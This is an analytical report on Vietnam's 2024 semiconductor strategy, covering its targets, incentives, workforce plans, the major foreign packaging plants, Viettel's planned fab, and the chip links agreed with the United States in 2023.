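# Vietnam's semiconductor strategy to 2030 and its place in US chip supply chains

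## What the 2024 strategy promises and how far it has got

Vietnam's semiconductor strategy is a government plan to build a chip industry between 2024 and 2050. Prime Minister Pham Minh Chinh signed it on 21 September 2024 as Decision 1018, and the government issued a companion training programme, Decision 1017, the same day. The targets for 2030 include at least 100 chip design companies, ten plants that package and test chips, one small chip factory and more than 50,000 engineers and graduates. Vietnam's chip industry already had sales of more than $21 billion in 2025, but foreign companies own most of it and mainly package and test chips made elsewhere. American companies own some of the largest plants, so US tariffs and export rules also affect the plan.

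### The three stages of chip production

To make a chip, engineers first design the circuit with specialised software, simulate it and send the finished file to a factory. A design company needs little machinery, but it needs experienced engineers, expensive software licences and enough money for a trial production run, or tape-out. One run can cost millions of dollars, according to Báo Tin tức và Dân tộc's *Việt Nam tìm hướng làm chủ chip chuyên dụng* (2026).

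Fabrication, the capital-intensive stage, comes next. A fab builds the circuit layer by layer on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, in halls with almost no dust. A fab for the most advanced chips costs more than $10 billion, and its engineers can spend years getting most of the chips on each wafer to work. Fabs for older kinds of chip cost far less, but still a lot by Vietnamese standards. Experts cited in VietNamNet's *Semiconductor cleanroom collaboration essential for Vietnam's chip growth* (2026) judged that a $60 million cleanroom cannot support a full production line.

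A packaging and testing plant cuts wafers into chips, encloses and connects each one, and checks that it works. These plants usually cost much less than fabs and employ many technicians and machine operators, so countries new to the industry tend to start with them.

That is where Vietnam is strongest. It also has a growing design sector, partly in the local offices of foreign firms. The American company Marvell, for example, has grown from 300 to more than 500 design engineers in Vietnam, according to Vo Xuan Hoai, deputy director of the state's National Innovation Center (Trong Dat, 2025, *Vietnam to have 50,000 semiconductor engineers*). Vietnam has no working fab, though the military-owned telecoms group Viettel began building one in January 2026.

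### The reasoning in Decision 1018

The plan is based on the formula C = SET + 1, where C stands for chips, S for specialised, E for the electronics industry and T for talent. The "+1" is Vietnam, as an additional, safe location for the world's chip companies.

A specialised chip does one job, such as running a camera or an electricity meter, while a general-purpose chip, such as a laptop's processor, does many. The Prime Minister of Vietnam's *Strategy for development of Vietnam's semiconductor industry through 2030* (2024) gives several reasons for preferring specialised chips. General-purpose chips waste power and money on narrow tasks. Only a few firms can make them, whereas specialised chips are so varied that newcomers can find openings. The strategy also argues that latecomers must start with specialised chips because they are easier and cheaper to produce.

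Much of this is sensible, because no Vietnamese company is going to displace Intel in laptop processors, and a chip for a meter or a sensor can be made with an older, cheaper process. The argument is weaker for AI chips, which the decision also puts at the centre of its research plans, because they include some of the hardest designs in the industry. And if each specialised chip sells in small numbers, the designer has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of that multi-million-dollar trial run.

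The E in the formula is meant to help with this, since a large electronics industry at home would give chip designers customers. The T comes first, because the government wants Vietnam to become a world centre for chip workers before it becomes one for chips. It plans agreements to supply workers to countries that are short of them.

The "+1" comes from multinational companies, which increasingly want a second production site in another country in case something happens to the first. The government argues that Vietnam is a good choice because it is politically stable, has partnerships with most of the chip-making powers and sits in the middle of a region with 70% of world output. But a company that fears a war or blockade in East Asia is only partly protected by a second site in the same part of the world.

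The roadmap has three phases. Until 2030, Vietnam plans to attract selected foreign investment and acquire basic capacity in every stage of production. From 2030 to 2040, it plans to combine foreign investment with self-reliance, and by 2050 it aims to be among the leading countries in chips and electronics. The targets for 2050 are more modest than that language suggests: three fabs, 20 packaging and testing plants, and $100 billion in annual revenue.

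### What the government has enacted

Decision 1018 lists tools for reaching its goals, including the highest incentives that central and local budgets can offer, a fund to soften the effect of the global minimum tax, help with power and water prices, and priority for domestic electronics in state purchasing. Tax breaks and grants have progressed fastest.

The Law on Digital Technology Industry, in force since 1 January 2026, offers a 5% corporate tax rate for 37 years to semiconductor projects worth at least VND6 trillion, or about $230 million (VnEconomy, 2026). According to VNA's *Vietnam to offer unprecedented incentives for digital tech companies*, these investors also pay no corporate tax for the first six years and half the rate for the next 13, and their land rent is waived for 22 years.

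Large multinationals cannot keep much of this. Under the global minimum tax, an international agreement that Vietnam applies, a group with revenue above €750 million a year broadly owes at least 15% on its profits in each country. If Vietnam charges 5%, a top-up tax takes most of the difference. So in Decree 182 of 2024 the government set up an Investment Support Fund to pay companies in cash instead. A chip project can qualify by spending VND1 trillion (about $39 million) within three years of its licence, according to KPMG's *Decree 182/2024/ND-CP* (2025). The fund can also cover up to half of the initial cost of research centres in chips and AI, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam offers up to 50% of initial investment costs*.

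A company deciding whether to build can't count on receiving a grant. The government gives final approval for each one and adjusts payments if requests exceed the fund's budget, according to PwC's *Decree 182/2024/NĐ-CP on investment support* (2025). Le Quang Manh, who chaired the National Assembly's finance committee, objected that the draft decree would mainly benefit multinational and foreign companies, according to The Investor's *Vietnam's parliament asks gov't to adjust draft Investment Support Fund decree*. That seems right, because the fund is meant to compensate companies affected by the minimum tax.

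Another measure, Circular 33 of 2025, aims to create demand for local chips. Makers of electronic equipment can get four years free of tax and nine at half the rate, and one of four ways to qualify is to use chips designed, produced, packaged or tested in Vietnam, VietNamNet reported. Because any one of those steps is enough, a chip designed and made abroad would count if it were packaged at a foreign-owned plant in Vietnam.

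For Vietnamese designers the trial run is the more pressing problem. Promising designs from universities and startups have stalled at that stage, and domestic demand for pilot production is only about 30,000 chips, according to People's Army Newspaper's *Viet Nam moving deeper into global, regional semiconductor value chains*. If the chips are small, they would all fit on a few dozen wafers. That is far too few to interest a foreign fab, so it makes sense to pool orders. In June 2026 the science ministry opened a centre in Hanoi where several designers can share one wafer and split the bill. The state will pay the full cost of prototyping at first and part of it later, according to Xinhua's *Vietnam launches 1st national chip prototyping center* (2026).

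State purchasing has moved more slowly. In March 2026 Deputy Prime Minister Nguyen Chi Dung proposed concentrating on three to five chip lines and testing state purchases of products containing Vietnamese chips, according to WTO Center's *Viet Nam joins every step of the global semiconductor value chain*. On 30 April the prime minister added chips to the official list of strategic technologies in Decision 21 of 2026. The science ministry then drafted a separate list of chips for priority state orders, which had 16 categories by early July (Bạch, 2026, *Đề xuất 16 dòng chip được Nhà nước ưu tiên đặt hàng*). The categories include AI chips for cameras, controllers for drones, 5G radio chips, and chips for battery management and secure identity cards, according to Vietnam Law Magazine's *Vietnam considers state commissioning for 16 specialised chip categories*.

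By September the list had grown to about 20 groups (Bạch, 2026, *Sắp có 20 nhóm chip chuyên dụng*). In December the ministry was still drawing it up (Ngô, 2026, *Sẽ có danh mục định hướng phát triển chip chuyên dụng*), so Vietnam has a draft but no list in force. The growth from a handful of chip lines to 20 groups is not encouraging either, because the list is meant to concentrate orders on a few products. Vietnamese chips lack first customers, and a government that spreads its orders over 20 groups may be a very small customer for each.

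An uninterrupted supply of power and water is probably worth more to a chip plant than a subsidised price. In People's Army Newspaper's *Expert gives advice to Viet Nam's semiconductor sector from Malaysia's experience*, Othman, a specialist on Malaysia's industry, named reliable electricity and water among the things Vietnam must attend to.

The government's own review in March 2026 found that ministries had completed 10 of the strategy's 38 tasks, had 24 under way and were late with none, according to Invest Vietnam's *Vietnam is gradually asserting its position in the global semiconductor value chain*. These figures track the ministries' assigned tasks, not what the industry can do.

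### Targets and results

Deputy Science Minister Pham Duc Long gave more useful numbers at a trade fair in Ho Chi Minh City on 3 December 2026. VietNamNet's *Vietnam's semiconductor revenue projected to exceed 23 billion USD in 2026* (2026) reported them alongside the latest revenue figures. The table compares these figures with the targets and includes the most complete count of engineers, which is older.

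| Target for 2030 | Latest count |
| --- | --- |
| At least 100 design companies | About 86 (December 2026) |
| 10 packaging and testing plants | 14 "projects" (December 2026) |
| 1 small fab | Under construction since January 2026 |
| Revenue above $25 billion a year | Over $21 billion in 2025; over $23 billion projected for 2026 |
| Value added in Vietnam of 10–15% | No figure among the December 2026 counts |
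| Over 50,000 engineers and graduates | About 15,000 engineers (August 2025) |

On this showing Vietnam has nearly met some of its targets four years early. Some caution is in order with each of them.

Hoai counted nearly 60 design companies in November 2025, up from about 40 two years earlier, and Invest Vietnam still wrote of "more than 50" in March 2026. A rise to 86 by December would be remarkably fast. Some of the increase may be real, but a change in what officials count as a design company would produce the same result.

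The "projects" in the second row may include plants that are not yet operating. The Vietnamese technology company FPT only began trial operations at its testing plant in November 2026, according to The Business Times' *Vietnam's domestic chip push gains ground as Viettel, FPT unveil new capabilities* (2026). A year earlier, Hoai had spoken of 15 "packaging, testing and production companies", which is a different category. Vietnam looks very likely to have ten working plants by 2030, but the figure of 14 does not show that it has them now.

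Better counts should follow from a set of indicators that the science ministry issued for the industry in September 2026. It has separate entries for packaging and testing plants, for fabs, and for the number of wafers and chips they process. According to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Ban hành bộ chỉ số đo lường sự phát triển* (2026), it defines the industry's revenue as the total from research, design, fabrication, packaging and testing, plus services, equipment, tools and materials for the industry. VietNamNet gives no definition for the $21 billion, so that figure may or may not follow the same rule.

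Either way, the figure measures sales. Suppose a plant receives $90 worth of finished wafers from its parent company abroad, packages them and ships the chips for $100. It adds $100 to the industry's revenue, though only $10 of that arose in Vietnam. The value-added target therefore deserves more attention than the revenue target. Value added in Vietnam is sales minus the cost of bought-in inputs, most of which are imported. Decision 1018 sets it at 10 to 15% of revenue by 2030, which is $2.5 billion to $3.75 billion on revenue of $25 billion. The other $21 billion or more would pay for inputs from elsewhere. Even the 2050 target is only 20 to 25%.

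Revenue needs to grow by only 2% a year from 2026 to reach $25 billion in 2030. At the current pace of 9 or 10%, it would reach that level in 2027. One more big packaging plant could provide most of the increase, even if no Vietnamese chip design reached the market.

The ministry's measure of value added may also overstate the result. It adds up items such as research spending and wages in Vietnam, purchases from domestic suppliers, depreciation of assets in Vietnam and the value of intellectual property created there. Depreciation on a Japanese testing machine would count as Vietnamese value, and so would a local supplier's sales, even if that supplier imports most of what it sells. Part of the value created in Vietnam also belongs to foreign shareholders. By March 2026 foreign investors had put $14.2 billion into 241 semiconductor projects. South Koreans held the largest share at 45.3%,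 ahead of investors from the Netherlands and Singapore, according to Bizhub's *Việt Nam becomes vital player in global semiconductor value chain* (2026). The Dutch and Singaporean shares may include money from other countries, since multinationals often invest through subsidiaries there.

### The 50,000 engineers

The two decisions define the workforce target differently. Decision 1018 sets a target of more than 50,000 engineers and graduates in Vietnam's industry by 2030, while Decision 1017, the Prime Minister of Vietnam's *Program on development of human resources for the semiconductor industry through 2030* (2024), sets a target of training at least 50,000. A graduate who takes a job in Taiwan counts only towards the second. Since the government also wants to send chip workers abroad, the gap between the two totals could be large.

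Decision 1017 divides the 50,000 into 42,000 engineers and bachelor's graduates, 7,500 master's students and 500 doctoral students. The English translation includes the postgraduates in the 42,000, but this is probably a slip, because the three numbers add up to exactly 50,000. At least 15,000 are for design and at least 35,000 for fabrication, packaging, testing and other work. About 5,000 should have deep expertise in AI. The programme also provides for intensive training of 1,300 lecturers, four national laboratories that universities and companies can share, and smaller laboratories at about 18 public universities.

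The fullest headcount, which Hoai gave to Trong Dat, dates from August 2025. Vietnam then had about 7,000 design engineers, nearly 1,000 more than before, and 7,000 to 8,000 engineers in packaging, testing, materials and equipment, for a total of roughly 15,000. It also had about 10,000 technicians, who do not count towards the target.

The workforce has to grow by about 25%, or some 6,600 people, a year to get from 15,000 in August 2025 to 50,000 at the end of 2030. Design needs about 15% a year to reach its target of 15,000, which is close to the rate it had just achieved, though officials were still giving the figure of 7,000 design workers in March 2026. The target is most likely to be missed in the other stages, which need to grow by 32 to 35% a year.

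Roughly 10,000 students entered microelectronics courses, across all branches of the field, at nearly 30 universities in 2024. They will graduate in 2028 or 2029. Trong Dat's interview opens with the claim that Vietnam adds about 10,000 semiconductor engineers a year, but that figure matches the number of new students, so it doesn't show that the country is producing enough engineers. It also can't be compared directly with the figure of about 6,000 that officials used in 2025 for people already at work, which seems to have covered only designers, before their number rose to 7,000.

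The figure of 6,000 also appears as a yearly total. Invest Vietnam says universities are "training" about 6,000 chip design engineers a year, while WTO Center says that many graduate each year. The first wording is more plausible. According to Hoai, the few earlier programmes produced a few hundred graduates a year. The design workforce of 7,000 also grew by less than 1,000, and it would have grown by more if 6,000 designers had been graduating annually.

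New graduates alone would not fill the gap by the end of 2030. With four-year degrees and a steady intake of 10,000 a year, the classes that entered in 2024, 2025 and 2026 would produce 30,000 graduates by then. Added to the existing 15,000, they would bring Vietnam to 45,000, assuming that nobody drops out, emigrates or takes a job in software. If the degrees take five years, the 2026 class would graduate too late to count. The rest has to come from retraining, and most of the 2025 increase came from engineers who moved from neighbouring fields.

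Retraining is the most doubtful part of the strategy. Vietnam relies heavily on three-month conversion courses, and it is unclear how well three months can prepare a chip engineer. Hoai answered this doubt by citing a course that his centre ran with FPT and the American design-software company Cadence. Marvell, Faraday, Viettel and others hired 45 of its 70 graduates, and the rest went abroad for further study. That is a good result for a small course with strong partners, but it is weak evidence of how courses for thousands of people at ordinary universities will perform.

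Another worry is that there will be too few jobs and that people with narrow training will be unable to find other work. Hoai replied that for highly skilled roles he worries "about shortages, not surpluses". The American company Coherent had added a plant in Dong Nai province and still could not find enough engineers. Graduates can also work in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Europe or the United States, and skills in packaging, testing and materials are useful in other industries.

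This is partly convincing, but Hoai's own numbers do not quite support it. Hoai expects Vietnam's chip industry to grow by 15 to 17% a year. If employment grew at the same rate, there would be work for about 32,000 to 35,000 engineers at the end of 2030, well short of 50,000. Hoai also hoped for 15 to 20 plants in packaging, testing, materials and equipment by then. Even 20 plants would need to hire 1,750 graduates each to employ 35,000, which is a lot for factories that run largely on technicians and operators. Smaller suppliers and the first fab would hire some, but it looks as though others would have to take jobs abroad for everyone to find chip work, and people who leave do not help meet the target in Decision 1018.

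Officials largely concede the point about teaching. Hoai identified two bottlenecks: universities lack laboratories where students can practise, and there are too few first-rate lecturers. In July 2025, ten months after the programme began, the education ministry was still asking universities for their year-by-year training plans (Bộ Giáo dục và Đào tạo, 2025). Work on the four shared laboratories was due to start only in 2026. That March, Nguyen Chi Dung acknowledged that highly skilled staff were still scarce and the domestic industry underdeveloped, according to Vietnam Economic News' *Vietnam pushes stronger drive to develop semiconductor industry*.

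## The plants of Intel, Amkor and Hana Micron, and the first Vietnamese fab

Intel's packaging and testing plant in Ho Chi Minh City exported $11.67 billion of goods in 2025, equal to more than half of the $21 billion in revenue that the science ministry counts for the whole industry. The American company Amkor and South Korea's Hana Micron run large plants in the north. Vietnamese companies are starting on a much smaller scale, and Viettel is building the country's first fab.

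### Intel in Ho Chi Minh City

Intel chose the Saigon Hi-Tech Park in 2006 and began production there in 2010. Intel's *Twenty Years of Partnership, Innovation, and Shared Prosperity* (2026) puts the company's commitment to Vietnam at $4.1 billion, but it is unclear how much of that Intel has spent. In April 2026, the park's managers put the amount spent at about $1.5 billion, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Intel relocates key assembly and testing lines to Ho Chi Minh City*. Kim Huat Ooi, then the plant's director, told Trong Hieu and Minh Hue (2023), in *Intel did not call off expansion in Vietnam due to power shortage*, that Intel had already reached that sum by January 2021. New production lines have arrived since, so the total is probably higher.

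The headcount has the same problem. The park's managers count 2,700 skilled jobs, the figure Intel was using when it announced its last investment, $475 million spent between 2019 and 2020. Intel now reports about 6,500, which is more credible, though this count of jobs "created" may include contractors.

This is Intel's largest packaging and testing site. Ooi said in 2023 that it did half of the company's packaging and testing, and Kenneth Tse, who now runs it, has put the share at more than half, according to VOV World. It has shipped over four billion units, and its current products include laptop processors made with 18A, Intel's most advanced process. Intel's manufacturing business works almost entirely on Intel's own products, according to the company's annual report for 2025, so Vietnam's biggest chip exporter effectively has Intel as its only customer.

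In 2023 Intel seemed to be losing interest in expanding in Vietnam. Reuters reported in February that the company might spend another $1 billion or so there. In November, in an article carried by BusinessWorld, Reuters reported that Intel had shelved the expansion around July. One anonymous source said Intel had given no reason. Another, who had attended meetings between American companies and Vietnamese leaders, said Intel had complained about unstable power supplies and excessive bureaucracy. Those problems may have been why Intel shelved the expansion, but the complaints don't prove it.

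Nguyen Mai, who chaired Vietnam's association of foreign-invested enterprises, called the explanation unfounded. He told Trong Hieu and Minh Hue that factories in industrial zones never lack electricity. This is hard to reconcile with the shortages of June 2023, which forced many manufacturers to suspend production. Mai argued more convincingly that Intel was under pressure from Nvidia and AMD and was choosing its investments accordingly. Intel had just announced large projects in Europe, which it later also cancelled.

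In July 2025, chief executive Lip-Bu Tan was cutting Intel's workforce by about 15%. In *Steps in the Right Direction*, Tan (2025) also cancelled the planned sites in Germany and Poland and said that Intel would move its packaging and testing in Costa Rica to Vietnam and Malaysia. Intel expects to finish the move by the end of 2026. The Hanoi Times reported that in October 2025 Tse asked Ho Chi Minh City's leaders for help with permits and with flying in the machinery.

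The lines from Costa Rica package chips for data-centre servers and network equipment. According to The Investor's *Intel shifts data center chip production line to Vietnam*, Intel has also brought a more demanding technique to the plant, called EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge). It connects neighbouring chips through a small piece of silicon embedded in the board beneath them, so that several small chips can work almost like one large one.

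The park's managers expect the plant's exports to rise by 25% in 2026, to $14.6 billion, a projection that Dân trí's *TPHCM có nhà máy Intel lớn nhất toàn cầu* (2026) repeated in September. That would be an increase of about $2.9 billion, but the ministry projects growth of only about $2 billion for the entire industry. Unless the rest of the industry is shrinking, either the two projections measure different things or one of them is wrong.

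Vietnam has benefited from Intel's troubles, but Intel's record in Costa Rica suggests those gains may not last. Intel closed its packaging and testing operations there in 2014 and moved the work to Asia, reopened them in 2020, and is now leaving again. At a meeting in Hanoi in October 2026, Intel, Apple and Meta expressed interest in wider cooperation, but Tuoi Tre News' *Apple, Intel, Meta seek to expand high-tech manufacturing in Vietnam* (2026) mentions no new project or sum.

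### Amkor in Bac Ninh

Amkor packages and tests chips for other companies, so its plant, unlike Intel's, does not depend on one firm's products. The plant opened in October 2023 in the Yen Phong 2C industrial park, near Hanoi. Amkor originally planned to invest $1.6 billion by 2035, starting with about $530 million. In 2024 it brought the remaining $1.07 billion forward and raised planned capacity from 1.2 billion to 3.6 billion units a year. These figures are registered capital and planned output. Actual spending and production could be much lower, as could the workforce, which is expected to reach several thousand at full capacity.

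Amkor's plant specialises in system-in-package, which puts several chips and small components into one module. The module replaces part of the circuit board, which saves space in phones and smartwatches. The plant also packages memory. Reuters reported in November 2024 that some of its equipment came from Amkor's factories in China.

The industry calls this advanced packaging, a term that covers a wide range of work. The kind in shortest supply places an AI processor beside stacks of memory on a shared base with extremely fine wiring. Amkor is making its largest investments in advanced packaging outside Vietnam. In September 2026 it raised its planned investment in Arizona, where it also has CHIPS Act support, to about $12 billion, more than seven times the Bac Ninh figure. In November it broke ground on a building in Gwangju, South Korea, to meet demand for AI packaging, according to Evertiq's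 *Amkor breaks ground on new building in South Korea* (2026). Bac Ninh may get some of this work later, but so far it handles high-volume packaging for consumer products.

### Hana Micron in Bac Giang

Hana Micron, which began in 2001 as an offshoot of Samsung, packages memory chips for Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korea's two big memory makers. Its Vietnamese subsidiary signed a long-term contract with SK Hynix in 2021 and opened a second factory in September 2023, in Bac Giang's Van Trung industrial park. The company planned for about 4,000 workers. Bac Giang became part of Bac Ninh province in July 2025, so Amkor and Hana Micron are now in the same province.

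Cho Hyung Rae, Hana Micron's vice-president in Vietnam, told Reuters in November 2024 that the company was spending about 1.3 trillion won ($930 million) up to 2026 to package older types of memory chips. Customers had asked it to move some capacity out of China.

A second reason is probably that Samsung and SK Hynix need their own cleanrooms and engineers for high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that sit beside AI processors and sell at high prices. Ordinary memory still needs packaging, but the methods are mature, so the chip makers can outsource it to a contractor they know in a country with lower wages. This gives Vietnam steady work for as long as the contracts last, and makes price the main reason for keeping the work there.

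Foreign investors are putting billions more dollars into chip testing, packaging and materials in Vietnam to meet demand from data centres, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Foreign investors pour billions into Vietnam's semiconductor sector* (2026).

### From an Arizona wafer to an American laptop

The main computing part of the Core Ultra Series 3, one of Intel's new laptop processors, starts as a wafer in Arizona or Oregon, where Intel runs the 18A process in high volume. Separate pieces handle graphics and connections to other devices, and TSMC makes some of these pieces in Taiwan. Intel may join the pieces on a silicon base at another of its sites before they reach Ho Chi Minh City.

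Plants in Vietnam mount the silicon on a substrate, a small board with fine copper wiring that links it to the rest of the computer. They then enclose it, test it and sort it by speed. The silicon and test machines come from abroad, as do most of the substrates and specialised chemicals. LG Innotek, a South Korean company, will open a substrate plant in Vietnam, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *LG Innotek to develop chip substrate plant in Vietnam* (2026). That would shorten the supply line and add some value in Vietnam, but the supplier would still be foreign.

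Intel sells the finished processor to a distributor or a computer maker. If the buyer assembles computers in the United States, the processor goes there directly. More often it goes to a laptop factory in Asia, and the American customer imports the laptop.

Most of the profit goes to Intel in the United States, which designs the processors and owns the brand. The Vietnamese plant is a subsidiary that sells to its parent at an internal price. Multinationals usually set such prices to cover a plant's costs plus a modest margin.

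A rough calculation suggests that little of the plant's export value arises in Vietnam. If each of the 6,500 workers costs Intel $30,000 a year, which is generous for Vietnam, labor costs total $195 million, or 1.7% of the plant's exports in 2025. Writing off $1.5 billion of buildings and machines over ten years adds another 1.3%, making 3% before local purchases and profit. To reach 10%, the bottom of the government's target for value added in Vietnam, the plant would need about $820 million more from those two sources. That is a lot for a factory whose most expensive inputs come from abroad. If Intel's figure were 3%, the rest of the industry would have to average nearly 19% for the industry as a whole to reach 10%.

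### Vietnam's share of US chip imports

By import value, Vietnam looks like a major chip supplier to the United States. In February 2023, the United States imported $562 million of chips from Vietnam, or 11.6% of its chip imports that month, according to US Census Bureau data. These figures predate Amkor's plant and the lines from Costa Rica, so they are a baseline and a poor guide to Vietnam's share today.

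US customs has generally treated a chip as coming from the country that packaged it, so the full price of a processor packaged in Vietnam counts as a Vietnamese import, even if the silicon inside was made in Arizona. The percentage is therefore a good measure of how much American buyers rely on the packaging plants, but it is almost no use for estimating what Vietnam earns.

It is harder to measure how many chips reach the United States only inside finished electronics, because customs data for a laptop don't show where its processor came from. At the February rate, US imports of chips from Vietnam would have come to about $6.7 billion in 2023, while Intel's plant alone exported $10.3 billion. Even if all those imported chips had been Intel's, more than a third of the plant's exports would have gone to other countries. One month is a weak basis for an annual estimate, but the gap is large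 and fits the way laptops are made. Much of what Hana Micron packages probably also travels inside other products, since memory goes into phones and computers assembled in Asian factories, including Samsung's phone plants in northern Vietnam.

Vietnam's trade with the whole world has the same pattern. Its semiconductor exports grew by 31.8% a year from 2006 to 2025 and its imports by 30%, according to a FedEx report cited in Viet Nam News' *Việt Nam seeks deeper role in global semiconductor value chain* (2026). Compounded over 19 years, exports grew about 190-fold and imports about 146-fold, so for every dollar of chips it imports, Vietnam exports only about 30% more than it did in 2006. This fits an industry that imports chips, works on them and re-exports them, though the ratio doesn't directly measure value added because some of the imports go into phones and televisions.

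### Viettel's fab, FPT's plant and the shared wafer

Viettel's fab, in the Hoa Lac high-tech park outside Hanoi, would add chip fabrication, the stage of production that Vietnam lacks. The company aims to start trial production by the end of 2027 and then improve the process until 2030. The fab would reportedly use technology of about 32 nanometres, a generation that Intel first sold in 2010. The number once described the size of a chip's smallest features, and a lower number means a newer process. The technology is old for a laptop but adequate for many of the specialised chips that the strategy favours.

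Cost is the weak point of Vietnam's first fab. In March 2025 the government approved VND12.8 trillion, then about $500 million, for a small plant. TSMC's first plant in Kumamoto, Japan, which makes chips of similar and somewhat newer generations, cost more than $8 billion. With about a sixteenth of that money, Viettel can build a pilot line or a small factory for chips that the state wants to make at home, and engineers will get experience there that they could not get elsewhere in Vietnam. The fab is very unlikely to match a large foreign one on price. Viettel must also import the equipment, mainly from Japanese, American and Dutch suppliers, and some of it may need export licences.

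FPT's new plant in Bac Ninh starts with testing, an easier stage of chip production, and is due to add packaging later. The plant could allow small Vietnamese chip designers to have their chips tested in Vietnam.

VSAP LAB, a start-up in Da Nang, is trying to go straight to advanced packaging. It has raised VND1.8 trillion (about $69 million) and planned to start operating in late 2026, according to Viet Nam News' *Unlocking bottlenecks to domestic production of semiconductors* (2026). It needs about 7.5 megawatts of power, which would cost about $5 million a year at full load and 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. That is a large expense for a company still waiting for stable orders and government contracts.

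These firms need Vietnamese designs to work on, and the shared-wafer centre that opened in June 2026 is meant to supply more of them. Vietnam Investment Review's *National semiconductor centre launched to boost chip research* (2026) gives its full name as the Vietnam National Multi-Project Wafer Coordination Centre. Much of the saving from sharing a wafer comes from the masks, the expensive stencils a fab uses to print circuits, because one set serves every design on the wafer. Each designer gets a few dozen or a few hundred chips to test.

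Trial runs cost Vietnamese designers between $30,000 and $200,000 and take 12 to 24 months, according to Viet Nam News' *Việt Nam moving deeper into global, regional semiconductor value chains* (2026). Other experts quote costs in the millions; the lower figures are probably for older processes or for runs that are already shared. Pooling should reduce the cost but may do less to shorten the wait, because shared wafers run on a fixed timetable and the centre has to book space in foreign fabs until Viettel's fab works.

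Even then, the centre could not bring Viettel enough work to fill its fab. A few dozen wafers could meet all domestic demand for trial production, while a commercial fab processes thousands a month. Viettel will need products that sell in volume, and chips for its own telecoms and defence equipment are the obvious place to start.

### What Vietnamese firms gain from the foreign plants

The strongest argument that foreign plants build local capability is that they train people. Intel says it has helped develop nearly 10,000 Vietnamese engineers, technicians and leaders in 20 years. In Le Courrier du Vietnam's *L'essor des ingénieurs vietnamiens du semi-conducteur sur la scène mondiale* (2026), Tse said that 95% of the plant's senior managers are Vietnamese, and that local engineers introduce new products and help write operating standards that Intel uses worldwide. These are Intel's claims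 about itself, but they are plausible, since it would be unlikely to give half of its packaging and testing to a site that could not solve its own problems. Engineers who leave take that experience to other employers. Intel has also donated more than 30 packaging and testing tools for teaching and research, which helps with the universities' shortage of laboratories.

The evidence on suppliers is weaker. Intel says it has helped more than 600 local suppliers to qualify, and Tuoi Tre News' *Intel Vietnam ships 4 billion products, generates $110bn in exports* (2026) repeats the figure. But Intel doesn't say how many of the 600 are Vietnamese-owned, how much it buys from them, or how many provide anything that ends up in a chip. Most of them could be firms that do transport, maintenance, cleaning and catering. Thomas Pang, acting head of the technology company Neuron Digital Group, told a conference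 in 2026 that Vietnam still had little activity in materials, equipment and wafer fabrication. If he is right, it is unlikely that hundreds of Vietnamese firms supply the core of the chipmaking process.

Power supply matters to both foreign and local plants. The shortages of 2023 were worst in the north, where Amkor, Hana Micron and now FPT and Viettel have their sites. Vietnam has since completed a high-voltage line to bring electricity there from the centre of the country, which should help, but demand is growing quickly. Viettel will have only one fab, so it can't move production to another country during a summer shortage as a multinational can.

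Technology transfer is the hardest part of the claim to support. When officials say that EMIB has come to Vietnam, they mean that Intel has moved it from one Intel site to another. Vietnamese engineers learn to run it, but no Vietnamese company gains the right to use it. Although Vietnam has Intel's largest packaging plant, VSAP LAB, which wants to master advanced packaging, had to send its engineers to the National University of Singapore to make its prototypes.

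## The 2023 partnership with the United States and the CHIPS Act money

In September 2023 Vietnam gave the United States the highest rank in its system of diplomatic ties. The two governments also promised to develop Vietnam's chip industry together, but the promise came with little money. Nearly all the subsidies in the CHIPS Act, the 2022 US law that supports chip production, must go to plants and research in the United States. Vietnam shares one small fund under the act with other partner countries, and neither government appears to have published how much of it Vietnam has received.

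### What the two governments agreed in Hanoi

Vietnam sorts its closer relationships into three main ranks: comprehensive partner, strategic partner and comprehensive strategic partner. The United States had held the lowest rank since 2013. On 10 September 2023, during President Joe Biden's visit to Hanoi, the two countries raised the relationship directly to the highest, putting the United States level with China, Russia, India and South Korea. The rank does not oblige either country to defend the other. Its main practical effect is probably inside Vietnam, where officials can take it as a sign that the Communist Party's leaders approve of working closely with Americans.

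In the Biden administration's *Joint Statement* (2023), Biden and Nguyen Phu Trong, general secretary of Vietnam's Communist Party, "pledged to support the rapid development of Vietnam's semiconductor ecosystem" and to improve the country's position in the supply chain. The only chip funding it specified was $2 million in US seed money for training, which Vietnam's government and private companies were supposed to add to later. The statement does not oblige either country to build plants, buy chips or spend more money.

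The partnership text is less firm on chips than on market-economy status, where it comes closest to a firm commitment. Vietnam had just asked for that status, which tends to lower the anti-dumping duties on a country's exports, and the United States promised to review the request as quickly as its law allowed. The Commerce Department kept that promise but rejected the request in August 2024.

The governments also signed a memorandum on chip supply chains, training and the wider industry to expand capacity in Vietnam "towards supporting US industry", according to The Investor's *US to help Vietnam boost semiconductor industry development*. On 11 September the State Department (2023) announced a partnership under the International Technology Security and Innovation (ITSI) Fund, the CHIPS Act money that the department can spend abroad. The partnership was to begin with a review of Vietnam's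 chip industry, regulations, workforce and infrastructure to guide "potential future collaboration". Congress had provided no new money for any of these announcements, according to *Vietnam*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, so most of the funding had to come from budgets that were probably already stretched.

### Why each side wanted it

China was a large part of the United States' reason for the partnership. Michael McCaul, the Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *McCaul Statement on the Comprehensive Strategic Partnership with Vietnam* that the partnership would strengthen deterrence against Chinese aggression. His support for a Democratic president's agreement helps explain why it outlasted the change of US administration in 2025.

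The United States also wanted more chips packaged outside China and Taiwan. Virginia Kent, who coordinated the ITSI Fund at the State Department, told VOV that the department was looking to Vietnam especially for packaging and testing, where American and other companies could build on plants they already had.

Vietnam wanted investment, technology and customers from the United States. It also has a territorial dispute with China in the South China Sea and benefits from having other powerful partners. But it will not choose between the United States and China. Vietnam has given China its top diplomatic rank since 2008, and the two countries signed 36 agreements when Xi Jinping visited Hanoi three months after Biden. Vietnam's defence policy rules out alliances, foreign bases and siding with one country against another. Trong called this approach "bamboo diplomacy" because bamboo bends without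 breaking.

At the signing, Trong stressed the principles behind the relationship, according to VOV World's *Vietnam, US establish Comprehensive Strategic Partnership for peace, cooperation, development*. In the joint statement, these include respect for "each other's political system". This matters to Vietnam's Communist Party because it has long suspected Washington of wanting to end its rule.

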